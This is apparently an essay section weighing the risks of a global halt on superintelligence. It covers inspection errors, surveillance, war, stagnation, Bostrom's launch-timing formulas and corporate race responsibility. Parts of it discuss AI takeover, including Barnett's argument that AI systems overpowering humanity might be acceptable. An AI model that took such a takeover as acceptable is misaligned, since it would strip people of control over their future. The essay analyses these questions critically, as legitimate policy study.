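If secret projects are rare, most accusations could be wrong even when the spies are skilled. Suppose they examine 100 suspicious sites, one of which hides a forbidden project, and that they recognise a real project 90% of the time and wrongly accuse an innocent site 5% of the time. About 85% of their accusations would be false.

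Some supporters of a halt openly accept the risk of war. Belrose quotes Yudkowsky's advice to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. She expects relations between countries inside and outside a pause to be hostile in any case.

Countries could also fight over AI even if there were no halt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. A treaty might calm those fears if its inspections were reliable, but otherwise it would give frightened governments a legal ground for striking first. An attack on a small country's data centre would be very unlikely to threaten humanity's survival, but one on China or the United States could lead to nuclear war.

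### What weapons inspectors may do

Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons, monitors more than 700 facilities. Scher and colleagues report that it uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, though no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors weigh vehicles leaving certain factories, and x-ray some of them, but not enter the factories.

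These inspectors watch materials and buildings, not ordinary people, and there is no sign that they have moved any country towards tyranny. National secrecy laws are a closer parallel to the proposed research ban. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making atomic weapons as secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. The United States also restricted the export of encryption as if it were a weapon, then relaxed the rules in 1996. The country remained a democracy throughout, although neither law involved tracking a whole profession.

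Arms control has a much worse record on war. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed inspectors, and invaded in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer virus, and both bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. All these attacks targeted much weaker countries. North Korea left the nuclear treaty, then tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions did not make it give up its programme.

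Nuclear arms control can fail in some countries without killing everyone, as it did when India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so the AI treaty they propose could not fail even once. If they are right, those enforcing it would have stronger reasons to intrude and to attack than those enforcing nuclear arms control have had.

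### When a danger might justify such powers

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explored the most extreme case, in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if nearly everybody refused to use one, a few people probably would, and police who acted only after a crime would be too late.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. States can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no world authority can reliably stop states from doing so. Reliably stopping individuals might take extraordinary surveillance. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. Software would analyse the recordings, and officers would be ready to intervene.

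*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* points out that Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes his view that the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is likely. Bostrom did not say that the world needs these measures now. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

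Such powers could also do more lasting harm than the disaster they are meant to prevent. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation. That would be the worst disaster in history, but humanity could recover from it, whereas a police state might be permanent. His argument supports these powers most strongly when the alternative is extinction and milder precautions would fail.

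### How much computing power a halt must watch

Superintelligence would fit Bostrom's example only if almost anyone could build it. In 2026 the most capable models come from huge data centres full of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but could find it quite difficult to detect one with fewer than 100. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them.

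While that remains true, enforcing a halt could mostly mean monitoring buildings. Two proposals for controlling AI development require nothing like a freedom tag. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register of chips, identity checks on buyers and limits built into the chips themselves. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes a still narrower plan to slow only the most capable systems, with verification among the few developers able to build them. It argues, however, that geopolitics is undermining this plan.

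The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year as algorithms improve. Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations with today's methods. Nobody knows the real figure.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Years until 10²⁴ operations are enough | Years until 10²² are enough |
|---|---|---|
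| By two-thirds, as in the past | 6 | 10 |
| By a third | 17 | 28 |
| By a tenth | 66 | 109 |

Once training the system took only 10²² operations, someone with sixteen H100s could do it in a week without being inspected. The chips would probably be cheaper by then too. Belrose expects computing power per dollar to double every two and a half years, which would cut the price of those sixteen from $500,000 to about $31,000 in a decade. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary people's computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

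This is why they want to restrict research, though they say they dislike the idea. A government that keeps track of a few thousand specialists today may not have to watch millions of computers later. If the restrictions failed, the government would have to choose between the surveillance Barnett fears and giving up the halt. A pause of a few years largely avoids this choice, but one lasting several decades depends on controlling ideas as well as chips.

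Even a short halt may now need more intrusive controls than the draft treaty allows for. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors would only need to check that nobody was training new ones. They warned that if models could do a substantial share of AI research, governments would need more invasive controls on how people used them. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement.

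Inspectors enforcing a halt might have to know what people were asking the strongest models to do. AI companies already look for some dangerous requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, but a government agency that read requests in search of forbidden research could learn a great deal about its citizens. Governments could avoid some of this surveillance by switching off the few models most useful for AI research or limiting them to approved users, but they could do little about open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

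## Is going without superintelligence, or getting it late, a catastrophe in itself?

A worldwide halt could do great harm even if it went as its supporters hope, with no war and no police state. If nobody ever built superintelligence, humanity might never achieve most of what it could have. If somebody built it sixty years from now, most people alive today would be dead before it could help them. Never building it would mainly hurt future generations, while a delay would mainly hurt people who already exist, so someone could call one a catastrophe and not the other.

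### Permanent stagnation

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* divides existential catastrophes into four kinds. Humanity could die out, survive without ever reaching technological maturity, reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed way, or reach it successfully and ruin its prospects later. Technological maturity means being able to produce goods and control nature about as well as anyone ever could. Bostrom calls the second kind permanent stagnation. A civilisation could stagnate by collapsing for good or repeatedly, but it could also level off in comfortable conditions, as it might under a lasting ban on superintelligence.

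The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects that, by this reasoning, a peaceful and ecologically balanced paradise lasting hundreds of millions of years would be a catastrophe on a par with nuclear war. Someone might accept that conclusion because, by the figures in *Astronomical Waste*, ten billion people on Earth are a ten-trillionth of the number who could live at one time in the Virgo Supercluster. If the value of the future is proportional to the number of good lives in it, a paradise that never spreads beyond Earth loses almost as much value as extinction does. Someone who thinks it is enough for people to survive and live well would say the paradise loses very little, and no discovery about AI could settle that disagreement.

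People might also settle other stars without superintelligence, since human researchers with today's AI might eventually learn how, even if it took them thousands of years longer. *Astronomical Waste* implies that this would hardly matter, because a delay of a million years loses only 0.1% of a billion-year future. However, Bostrom said in a 2023 interview that all the paths to really great futures ultimately lead through superintelligence, according to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a post by thezvi that quotes the interview at length.

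The philosopher William MacAskill gives reasons to doubt that human researchers would get as far without superintelligence. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical discussion of his book *What We Owe the Future*, traces his argument to two trends. Innovation gets harder as technology advances, and people have fewer children as countries get richer, so the population stops growing. In Patel's *Will MacAskill*, a podcast interview, MacAskill accepts a simple model in which progress depends on the number of people, the fraction who do research and how productive those researchers are.

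Economists at Stanford and the London School of Economics have estimated that each doubling of the level of technology takes four times as much research as the one before. If the number of researchers stayed the same and one doubling took ten years, the next would take 40 and the one after that 160. Recruiting more researchers helps only for a while. If one person in a thousand does research now, raising that to one in fifty would allow only about two more doublings at the old pace.

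AI could supply the missing researchers, because copying a program is much quicker than raising and educating a child. A ban would limit the world to the help existing models can give. Stagnation would then be dangerous as well as disappointing, since by Ord's estimate of background risk, a thousand years of it would carry a 59% chance of existential catastrophe.

### How a temporary ban could become permanent

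A permanent ban could come about even if nobody wants one. Bostrom compares the people who must decide when to launch superintelligence to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps hesitating at the edge. People often dread something far more when it is about to happen than when it is a week away. Officials could sincerely plan to launch next year, find the danger too frightening when the day comes, and set a new date, only to postpone again for the same reason.

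Endless postponement could also happen if everyone involved were perfectly rational. Healthy fifty-year-olds in charge might have good reason to wait twenty years for a safer launch. Twenty years later, other healthy fifty-year-olds would hold their posts and have the same reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this if several developers could launch. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over the date. An agreement that ended the race would also remove the main pressure to stop waiting.

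In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that laws would hold back advanced AI for more than a decade with no fixed end date, though not necessarily for ever. Some of the moratoriums he cited were short. Biologists soon resumed the DNA experiments they had stopped in 1974, and in 2014 the United States halted funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but lifted the halt in 2017. Others led to lasting prohibitions. The nuclear powers suspended their tests in 1958, and although the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, a 1963 treaty banned all tests above ground. Many countries still forbid human cloning.

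Germany's nuclear shutdown is the clearest example of a short halt that became permanent. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the government shut the country's oldest reactors for three months. It then decided to give up nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 2023.

An AI pause could follow the same course if the law required companies to prove a system safe before launching it. Barnett doubted that they could do so within decades, because a system might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. Legislators who only wanted a high standard of evidence could therefore pass a permanent ban by accident. Computing power would also build up during the pause, so a longer pause would make the restart more abrupt and give officials another reason to hesitate to end it.

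In the 2023 interview, Bostrom worried more about public opinion. He feared AI might become so stigmatized that nobody could say anything good about it, and that surveillance, propaganda and censorship could then make this attitude permanent. He called this a "permafrost", in which nobody ever develops advanced AI. He still thought it unlikely and wanted people to worry slightly more about AI than they did, but opinion had changed so quickly over the previous year that the idea seemed less far-fetched to him than before. President Trump opposes even a slowdown, so a permafrost looks distant in 2026.

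### How long a ban could last

Permanence is a very demanding condition. MacAskill told Patel that economic and technological progress is hard to prevent in the long run because the rewards are so great. If thousands of societies stood still and one kept growing, that one would eventually make up nearly the whole world economy. With a thousand equal societies and growth of 2% a year, the growing one would take about 350 years to produce more than all the others together. Germany's decision against nuclear power did not stop France from using it.

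A worldwide ban would try to stop countries from resuming development by punishing any that did. But it would have to be enforced through every war, revolution and change of government, without help from the kind of AI that might let a dictatorship last for millions of years. thezvi put the chance that humanity would never build AGI between 1% and 10%, assuming AGI is not too hard to build and civilisation survives the next few decades.

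The ban would not have to last for ever to do permanent damage, however. It would only have to last until something else destroyed humanity. Suppose the ban has a yearly chance *k* of ending, the background risk is *h* a year, and superintelligence would remove that risk. The chance that catastrophe comes before the ban ends is then

*h* / (*h* + *k*).

With Ord's background risk and a 1% chance each year that the ban ends, there is about an 8% chance that catastrophe comes before the ban ends. That rises to about 90% if the ban has only a 1% chance of ending each century. These figures assume that nobody finds another way to make the world safer. Even so, the worry that a ban could outlast humanity is more realistic than the worry about a permanent ban in an otherwise safe world.

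Prominent supporters of a ban agree that never building superintelligence would be terrible. Yudkowsky and Soares want to build it eventually, and Bostrom notes that they suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to guide the world through the transition. Rob Bensinger, who worked with them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2022 that its leaders thought "humanity never builds AGI" would be the worst catastrophe in history and would destroy nearly all of the future's value. But he thought the world was far more likely to be too hasty than too cautious, and that haste would do far more damage.

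People can agree that an outcome would be tragic but disagree about how tragic. thezvi would accept some risk of extinction to avoid a future without AGI, more than 2% but far less than 50%. If extinction is worth 0 and a successful launch 100, someone who would accept at most a 10% risk must value a world that never builds AGI at 90. By the same reasoning, thezvi values such a world at well over half the best outcome. If it kept almost none of that value, as Bensinger's statement implies, and the only choice were between launching now and never launching, even a 90% risk of extinction would be worth taking. Supporters of a ban can avoid that conclusion because they expect to have another chance later, when the risk is lower.

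### What a delay costs people now alive

Anyone who dies during a temporary ban on superintelligence cannot benefit from the technology later. Worldwide, 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by reversing ageing as well as curing diseases. He measures the loss in years of life.

His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today is a little over 30 and can expect to live about 40 more years. Suppose that after a successful launch, everyone has the yearly risk of death that healthy people in their early twenties have in rich countries today, which is about 0.07%. They would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy as long as

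(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. Someone who wanted only to live as long as possible, and had to choose between now and never, would therefore accept a 97% risk of human extinction.

The figure is so high because never launching means certain death within a few decades. It falls once people can wait for a safer launch. Bostrom's formula for the best number of years to wait is

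*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. As in his rule for when to stop waiting, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and *r* is the rate of safety progress. If research removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), so an improvement of 10% a year makes *r* about 0.105. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately.

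If the risk that superintelligence kills everyone is 20% today and falls each year by a tenth of its current level, the best wait before launching is about eight months. If the risk today is 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

Minimising existential risk means waiting 30 years in the 20% case and about 39 years in the 50% case, using Ord's figure for the background risk. The table applies both standards to the 20% case.

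| Wait before launch | Risk that the launch kills everyone | Average remaining life of people now alive | Chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 years | 80% |
| 8 months | 19% | 1,121 years | 81% |
| 10 years | 7% | 1,023 years | 92% |
| 30 years | 0.8% | 677 years | 96.5% |

The two standards give such different results because a person who dies during a pause loses everything the pause was meant to protect, while humanity as a whole loses almost nothing. Each year of waiting brings a 2.5% chance that a person now alive will die before the launch. The yearly chance of a catastrophe for humanity is 0.09%, about 28 times smaller.

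The table also shows that a small amount of concern for future people changes the answer considerably. Waiting ten years instead of eight months cuts the life expectancy of people now alive by about 9% but raises humanity's chance of survival by 11 percentage points. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations would wait almost 11 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

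People now alive would also differ over when to launch. By the same formula and with the same 20% risk, someone who expects to live ten more years would want to launch at once, while someone who expects to live sixty would wait four years. Bostrom argues that policies which give extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

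Some of the results are hard to accept. If safety improved by only 1% a year, the formula would favour launching immediately with a 50% chance of killing everyone, because waiting would reduce the risk so little. Some of Bostrom's refinements lengthen the wait. For example, discounting future years by 3% a year extends it from eight months to just over two and a half years in the 20% case.

### What people would agree to

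Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that people care about their descendants and about whether humanity has a future, as well as about how long and how well they themselves live. He guesses that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but the guess is plausible. Bostrom himself observes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and one of his refinements gives less weight to each extra year of an already long life.

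Bostrom expects the effects of people's concern for one another to roughly cancel out. An old man might accept a later launch for the sake of his grandchildren, but they might want an earlier one to save him. This reasoning covers only people who already exist. People not yet born can't want an earlier launch for the sake of those alive now, so there is no similar concern to balance a living person's concern for them.

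Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before developers launch superintelligence. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery makes the omission more noticeable, since patients normally decide for themselves whether to have an operation. Requiring a majority would not fully solve the problem, because a dying minority might badly want a launch that healthier people had voted to postpone. But the minority would lose a chance of rescue, whereas a launch against the majority's wishes could kill everyone who had opposed it.

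Häggström's angriest charge is that Bostrom has left himself an easy way out, because readers may take the paper as an argument for hurrying, while Bostrom can answer any attack by saying he only worked out what follows from one moral view. This is partly unfair, since the title restricts the paper to existing people and Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He has also defended the method in an online discussion, arguing that philosophers often study one moral view at a time and that his earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view. But in the abstract he writes, without qualification, that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. That is true of people now alive but not of humanity, which does not die of old age.

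### Killing some people so that others can live longer

One reader of the paper pointed out that Bostrom's arithmetic gives the same result for a 97% chance of killing everybody as for the certainty of killing 97% of people, because the average person has a 3% chance of living 1,400 years in both cases. Under the model, it would therefore be better to deliberately kill about eight billion people so that the remaining 250 million could live very long lives, which nearly everyone would call monstrous.

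The gamble may be even worse than the massacre. The 3% of people who survived the massacre could have children and rebuild, but a failed gamble would leave nobody. Anyone who cares at all about future generations therefore has a reason to prefer the massacre, and anyone who finds the massacre unacceptable should think at least as badly of the gamble.

Bostrom replied that the 97% calculation shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. He said he had added the later models because the first one leaves out so much. He also thought there might be moral reasons to treat killing people at random differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the outcomes were the same.

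The reply deals with the 97% figure better than with the principle behind it. In the worked examples, the best time to launch is when the risk is about 19%, which by the same arithmetic is equivalent to killing about 1.5 billion people. The distinction between killing and allowing deaths also seems weak here, since a company that launches a system it believes has a 19% chance of killing everyone is taking an action. However, governments accept some deaths for large benefits. They allow cars, for example, knowing they will kill many people who never agreed to the risk. The objection shows that raising average lifespan cannot be the only thing that matters, but not that it is irrelevant.

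### Whether superintelligence would make lives much longer

Nobody knows whether superintelligence would extend life to 1,400 years. Ageing might be harder to reverse than Bostrom supposes, or the owners of the technology might not share it. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never case would fall from 97% to 33%, and the best wait in the 20% example would rise from eight months to about 11 years.

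Doubt about whether people would live that long makes much less difference. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a successful launch leads to lives of 1,400 years, and that otherwise people live as long as they would have anyway. The best wait is still less than three years, because even a small chance of so many extra years accounts for most of the average lifespan. A sceptic therefore has to be almost certain that radical life extension would fail, or reject the idea that a 1,400-year life is 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Rejecting that idea is reasonable, and many people probably would.

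Doctors might also learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of existing AI. A delay would then do much less harm to people now alive. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. He thinks it might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because the wait would carry no more risk of death than about ten years does now. He mentions this only as a variation on his main models and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Anyone who wants a long pause and fewer deaths during it has a good reason to support research on ageing.

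### Does utilitarianism favour delay?

The impersonal standard seems to support delay much more clearly, since *Astronomical Waste* concludes that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth a very long wait. Many people who cite that argument are utilitarians, who think the best action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, whoever enjoys it. But Barnett argues that utilitarianism does not clearly support delaying AI.

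Barnett argues that a large enough asteroid would leave nobody to enjoy the future, whereas AI systems that killed or overpowered humanity could build a civilisation of their own. If those systems were conscious and lived well, a consistent utilitarian ought to count their well-being as much as ours. He therefore suspects that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species, which utilitarians are supposed to reject. He accepts that they could defend delay by arguing that AI systems would not be conscious, or would create less well-being than people would, but says that few of them have made that case in any detail.

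If the long-term future would be about equally good either way, only the interests of people now alive are left to consider. Barnett agrees that human extinction would be a disaster for them, but says they would also lose a great deal from delay. He says those who put the risk of extinction below about 15% would do better to speed AI up. That threshold is close to the 19% at which launching becomes best in the examples from Bostrom's formula.

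Barnett's critics answer that it is a very strong claim that a civilisation of AI systems would be as valuable as ours, and that he offers no evidence for it. Barnett replies that nobody has evidence for the opposite either, so people should suspend judgement. But suspending judgement does not make the two futures equal. Let *v* be the expected value of a future that AI systems have taken over, as a fraction of the value of one that people control. If a delay lowers the chance of a takeover by one percentage point and the future lasts a billion years, the delay is worth up to

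0.01 × (1 − *v*) × 1,000,000,000 years.

Even if *v* is 0.99, that comes to 100,000 years. Barnett's argument therefore works only if the future after an AI takeover would be, on average, at least as good as one that people controlled. A utilitarian who believed it would be better should welcome a takeover, but few utilitarians do.

Uncertainty about *v* is a reason for a utilitarian to wait. Thirty years is a tiny fraction of a billion years, and researchers might use the time to find out whether AI systems can be conscious and what kind of lives they would have. After learning more, people could still choose to hand the future over to AI, but they could not reverse an AI takeover.

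*Astronomical Waste* assumes that a civilisation spreading through space will be just as valuable however late it starts. Barnett argues that if human values are so fragile that a small mistake in designing AI could ruin the future, a million years of cultural and biological change might ruin it too. This is a good reason to doubt that a delay of ten million years could be worthwhile, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a delay of thirty years could be.

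## Do these catastrophes all come down to someone else's incautious AI?

People who want AI slowed attribute many of these dangers to someone else's recklessness. If a company pauses and a reckless competitor overtakes it and causes a disaster, for example, they blame the competitor. The reduction claim is that another actor's incautious AI is the real cause of every catastrophe that critics blame on overcaution. If that is right, caution is never dangerous in itself, and the only problem is that some people are not cautious enough.

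We can test the claim by imagining that every company and government is always as cautious about AI as the one the critics complain about. If this would prevent the catastrophe, the catastrophe depended on someone else's haste. A slow car on a motorway is in danger from speeding lorries, but not if everyone else drives slowly too. If the car is taking someone with a heart attack to hospital, though, the passenger may die however slowly everyone else drives.

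| Route | Does it depend on someone's incautious AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The lead passes to careless developers | Yes | Equally careful competitors would stop at the same signs of danger, so no careless one would overtake the company that paused. |
| The lead passes to an authoritarian state | Partly | Equal care would make the state less likely to lose control of its AI, but a ruler could take every precaution and still use obedient AI to stay in power for ever. |
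| Computing power accumulates unused | Yes, if the harm comes from a rushed restart | Developers who stayed cautious would leave the extra chips idle or use them for safety research. |
| The pause is a waste, or the campaign for it backfires | Yes, if the harm comes from a later launch | A useless pause does most harm by making people unwilling to pause again, and people who stayed cautious would still be willing. |
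| Other dangers build up during the delay | No | An engineered disease could spread even if nobody had built dangerous AI. |
| Enforcement leads to tyranny or war | No | Officials can abuse their powers, and governments can fight over false accusations, when nobody is building forbidden AI. |
| Advanced AI never comes | No | The more cautious everyone is, the longer the ban is likely to last. |

An authoritarian state could take the lead even if it slowed down as much as everyone else. Careful developers would probably stop at some level of capability and wait until the next step was safe. A country six months behind could keep working until it reached that level, without being careless, and both countries would then restart from the same point. Either might be the first to build an AI that obeyed its rulers perfectly.

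Even if every government were equally cautious, they would still want inspectors, because none could be sure that the others were cautious. Inspectors make mistakes, and a government could go to war over an AI project that did not exist, as happened in 2003 over Iraq's supposed weapons.

### Catastrophes in a perfectly careful world

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, considers a world much like the one in this test. He supposes that restraint binds every developer, that people can start and stop it rationally, and that its only side effect is delay. Even then, he argues, delay has a downside, because the background risk remains. He puts that risk at about 0.1% a year, so another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

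Carlsmith thinks this would be easy for several years, though perhaps not for decades. In the earlier example of a 20% risk that falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the yearly improvement drops below his threshold after roughly 30 years. If every country kept to the halt for 100 years instead, humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe would be about 91% rather than 96.5%, even though nobody had built a careless AI.

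Carlsmith admits that his imagined world is a little strange, because people wise enough to coordinate perfectly on AI would presumably do more about engineered diseases too. If everyone were equally careful with every technology, only the natural dangers in Ord's list would remain, and the risk would be about 0.02% a century instead of 8.7%. This might support the broader claim that overcaution is harmless unless somebody is careless about something. But that claim is no longer specifically about AI, and an AI treaty would not make terrorists more careful with viruses.

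A sincere agreement could also prove hard to end. To decide whether the next model was safe, inspectors would need to know in detail how its developers had built it. If some inspectors were Chinese, the American government would expect China to learn America's best methods, and China would have the same worry about American inspectors. Carlsmith considers this a serious obstacle to any international system meant to approve new models as well as forbid them. Two careful countries that both wanted to resume could therefore have no way to agree on when to do so.

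The claim that these catastrophes all come down to someone else's incautious AI is therefore false. It does hold for the danger that people in the industry mention most, a careless rival, and it partly holds for several others. People also disagree about what follows where it holds.

### Two conclusions from the same fact

If the danger comes from a careless rival, the obvious remedy is to get that rival to take more care. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, writes that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else will build it otherwise. He puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits. He says the clear solution, in principle, is to use agreements and enforcement to stop anyone from building it until people understand far better how to do so safely.

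Others make the same argument. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that developers carry on partly because they think someone else will if they don't. He thought they were wrong to believe that nobody could stop the race, since governments could cut off the supply of chips. According to *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

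On this view, there is still a difference in kind. If one factory in a town stops dumping poison in the river and loses its customers to a factory that still does, the town needs a rule for both factories. Nobody would conclude that the town cares too much about clean water.

But the manager of the first factory still has to decide what to do before there is a rule. Anthropic faced this decision in February 2026, when it replaced the policy under which it had promised in 2023 to pause if its safety measures fell behind. The new version separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the unconditional commitments include keeping certain protections in place once a model reaches the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Under the industry recommendations, developers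 whose models reach certain levels of capability should make a strong argument that those models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will work towards that standard but does not promise to meet it alone. Some of the industry recommendations were promises in the old policy.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's reason, which was that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". On this reasoning, the careless developers are at fault, but Anthropic has to plan around their carelessness as if its own choices couldn't change it. However, competitors may slow down when a company does.

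### If one company refuses, another will accept

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined this kind of reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his cases, a scientist considers a job developing chemical weapons, knowing that somebody else will take it if he refuses. Glover observed that most people don't take this excuse very seriously, but that anyone who judges decisions wholly by their consequences will find it very hard to answer. He accepted the uncomfortable conclusion that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference.

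Glover also thought that acts rarely make as little difference as people suppose. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, retells his story of a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each plate holds a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice what any single bandit did, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one lunch.

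An AI company that says the race would go on without it may be making the bandits' mistake. In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its competitors slow down somewhat too, so the race goes on but is less dangerous. The excuse would be sound only if a competitor took over the company's researchers, chips and customers and did exactly the same work just as quickly.

People often reply to this excuse by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover found this reply weak because the answer depends on how one describes the act. If every AI company paused, the world would probably be safer. But the company may describe its choice as pausing while a reckless competitor carries on, and not every company can do that, since there would be no reckless competitor left. So imagining that everyone behaves well does little to help the company decide what to do when a competitor is reckless.

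The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that counting consequences leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what we fail to stop others from doing. In his best-known example, a traveller called Jim comes to a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to let the others go if Jim shoots one of them. If Jim refuses, all twenty will die. Williams was inclined to think Jim should accept, but objected to treating the answer as obvious. His objection was part of a wider concern for integrity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, in much of his work he tried to show how moral thinking could avoid alienating people from their deepest values.

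Suppose a careful company's AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a careless rival's has a 20% chance. If the company races and wins, the expected number of deaths falls by about 800 million. But if its AI kills everyone, the company itself will have killed eight billion people. One reason Carlsmith gives for dropping out of the race is that a company might find this unacceptable even if someone else was going to do it anyway.

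Jim has a better case for shooting than the company has for racing. The captain will certainly kill his victims if Jim refuses, whereas the rival may stop or its AI may turn out to be safe. In Williams's story, the villagers also beg Jim to accept, but nobody has asked the world's population whether it wants AI companies to race on its behalf. But people who die because a careful company would not risk causing harm itself have little reason to admire it. Williams's argument is a reason to give more weight to a company's own part in a disaster, but not to ignore a disaster the company might have prevented.

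### Blaming someone and deciding what to do

The reduction claim also resembles a rule that courts use. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré asked why people say that a dropped match caused a fire when the fire also needed oxygen. Their answer, as Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law* explains, was that oxygen is a normal background condition, while dropping a match is an abnormal event. In the reduction claim, a careful company's pause corresponds to the oxygen and the rival's launch to the match. Hart and Honoré also held that another person's later act breaks the chain of causation only if it is free, voluntary and informed. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for both principles in psychological experiments, which may help explain why the reduction claim sounds natural.

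Someone who forces another person to respond can still be responsible for the harm that follows, as *R v Pagett* showed in 1983. A man fired at police while holding a girl in front of him, and the officers shot back and killed her. The English courts held the man responsible for her death because the officers were defending themselves. According to tutor2u's *R v Pagett (1983)*, a third party breaks the chain of causation only by acting freely, deliberately and independently of the accused. By this standard, a country that frightens another into a reckless race cannot put all the blame on the other. A company that merely pauses forces nobody to act, so it would bear less blame under the same reasoning. The answer is less clear if the rival honestly believed its AI was safe, because its choice was free but badly informed.

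Courts hold people responsible for carelessness that lets someone else do wrong if guarding against that wrong was part of their duty. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the front door unlocked, and a thief came in and stole some jewellery. The thief acted freely and deliberately, but the decorator had to pay because keeping thieves out was part of his duty to the owner.

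In any case, these rules settle who is to blame after the harm is done. Suppose a driver with a green light sees that a lorry is about to run the red. If he drives on and dies, the lorry driver is to blame, but the first driver should still have braked. Even if the reduction claim is right about who is to blame for a catastrophe, it could still be bad advice for someone who could have prevented it.

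In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) proposes a definition of harm that suits people who are still deciding what to do. An act harms people if they end up worse off than they would have been had the agent acted differently, even if other people's acts also contributed. By that definition, a company harms everyone if its pause lets a careless rival destroy the world, even though the company did nothing reckless.

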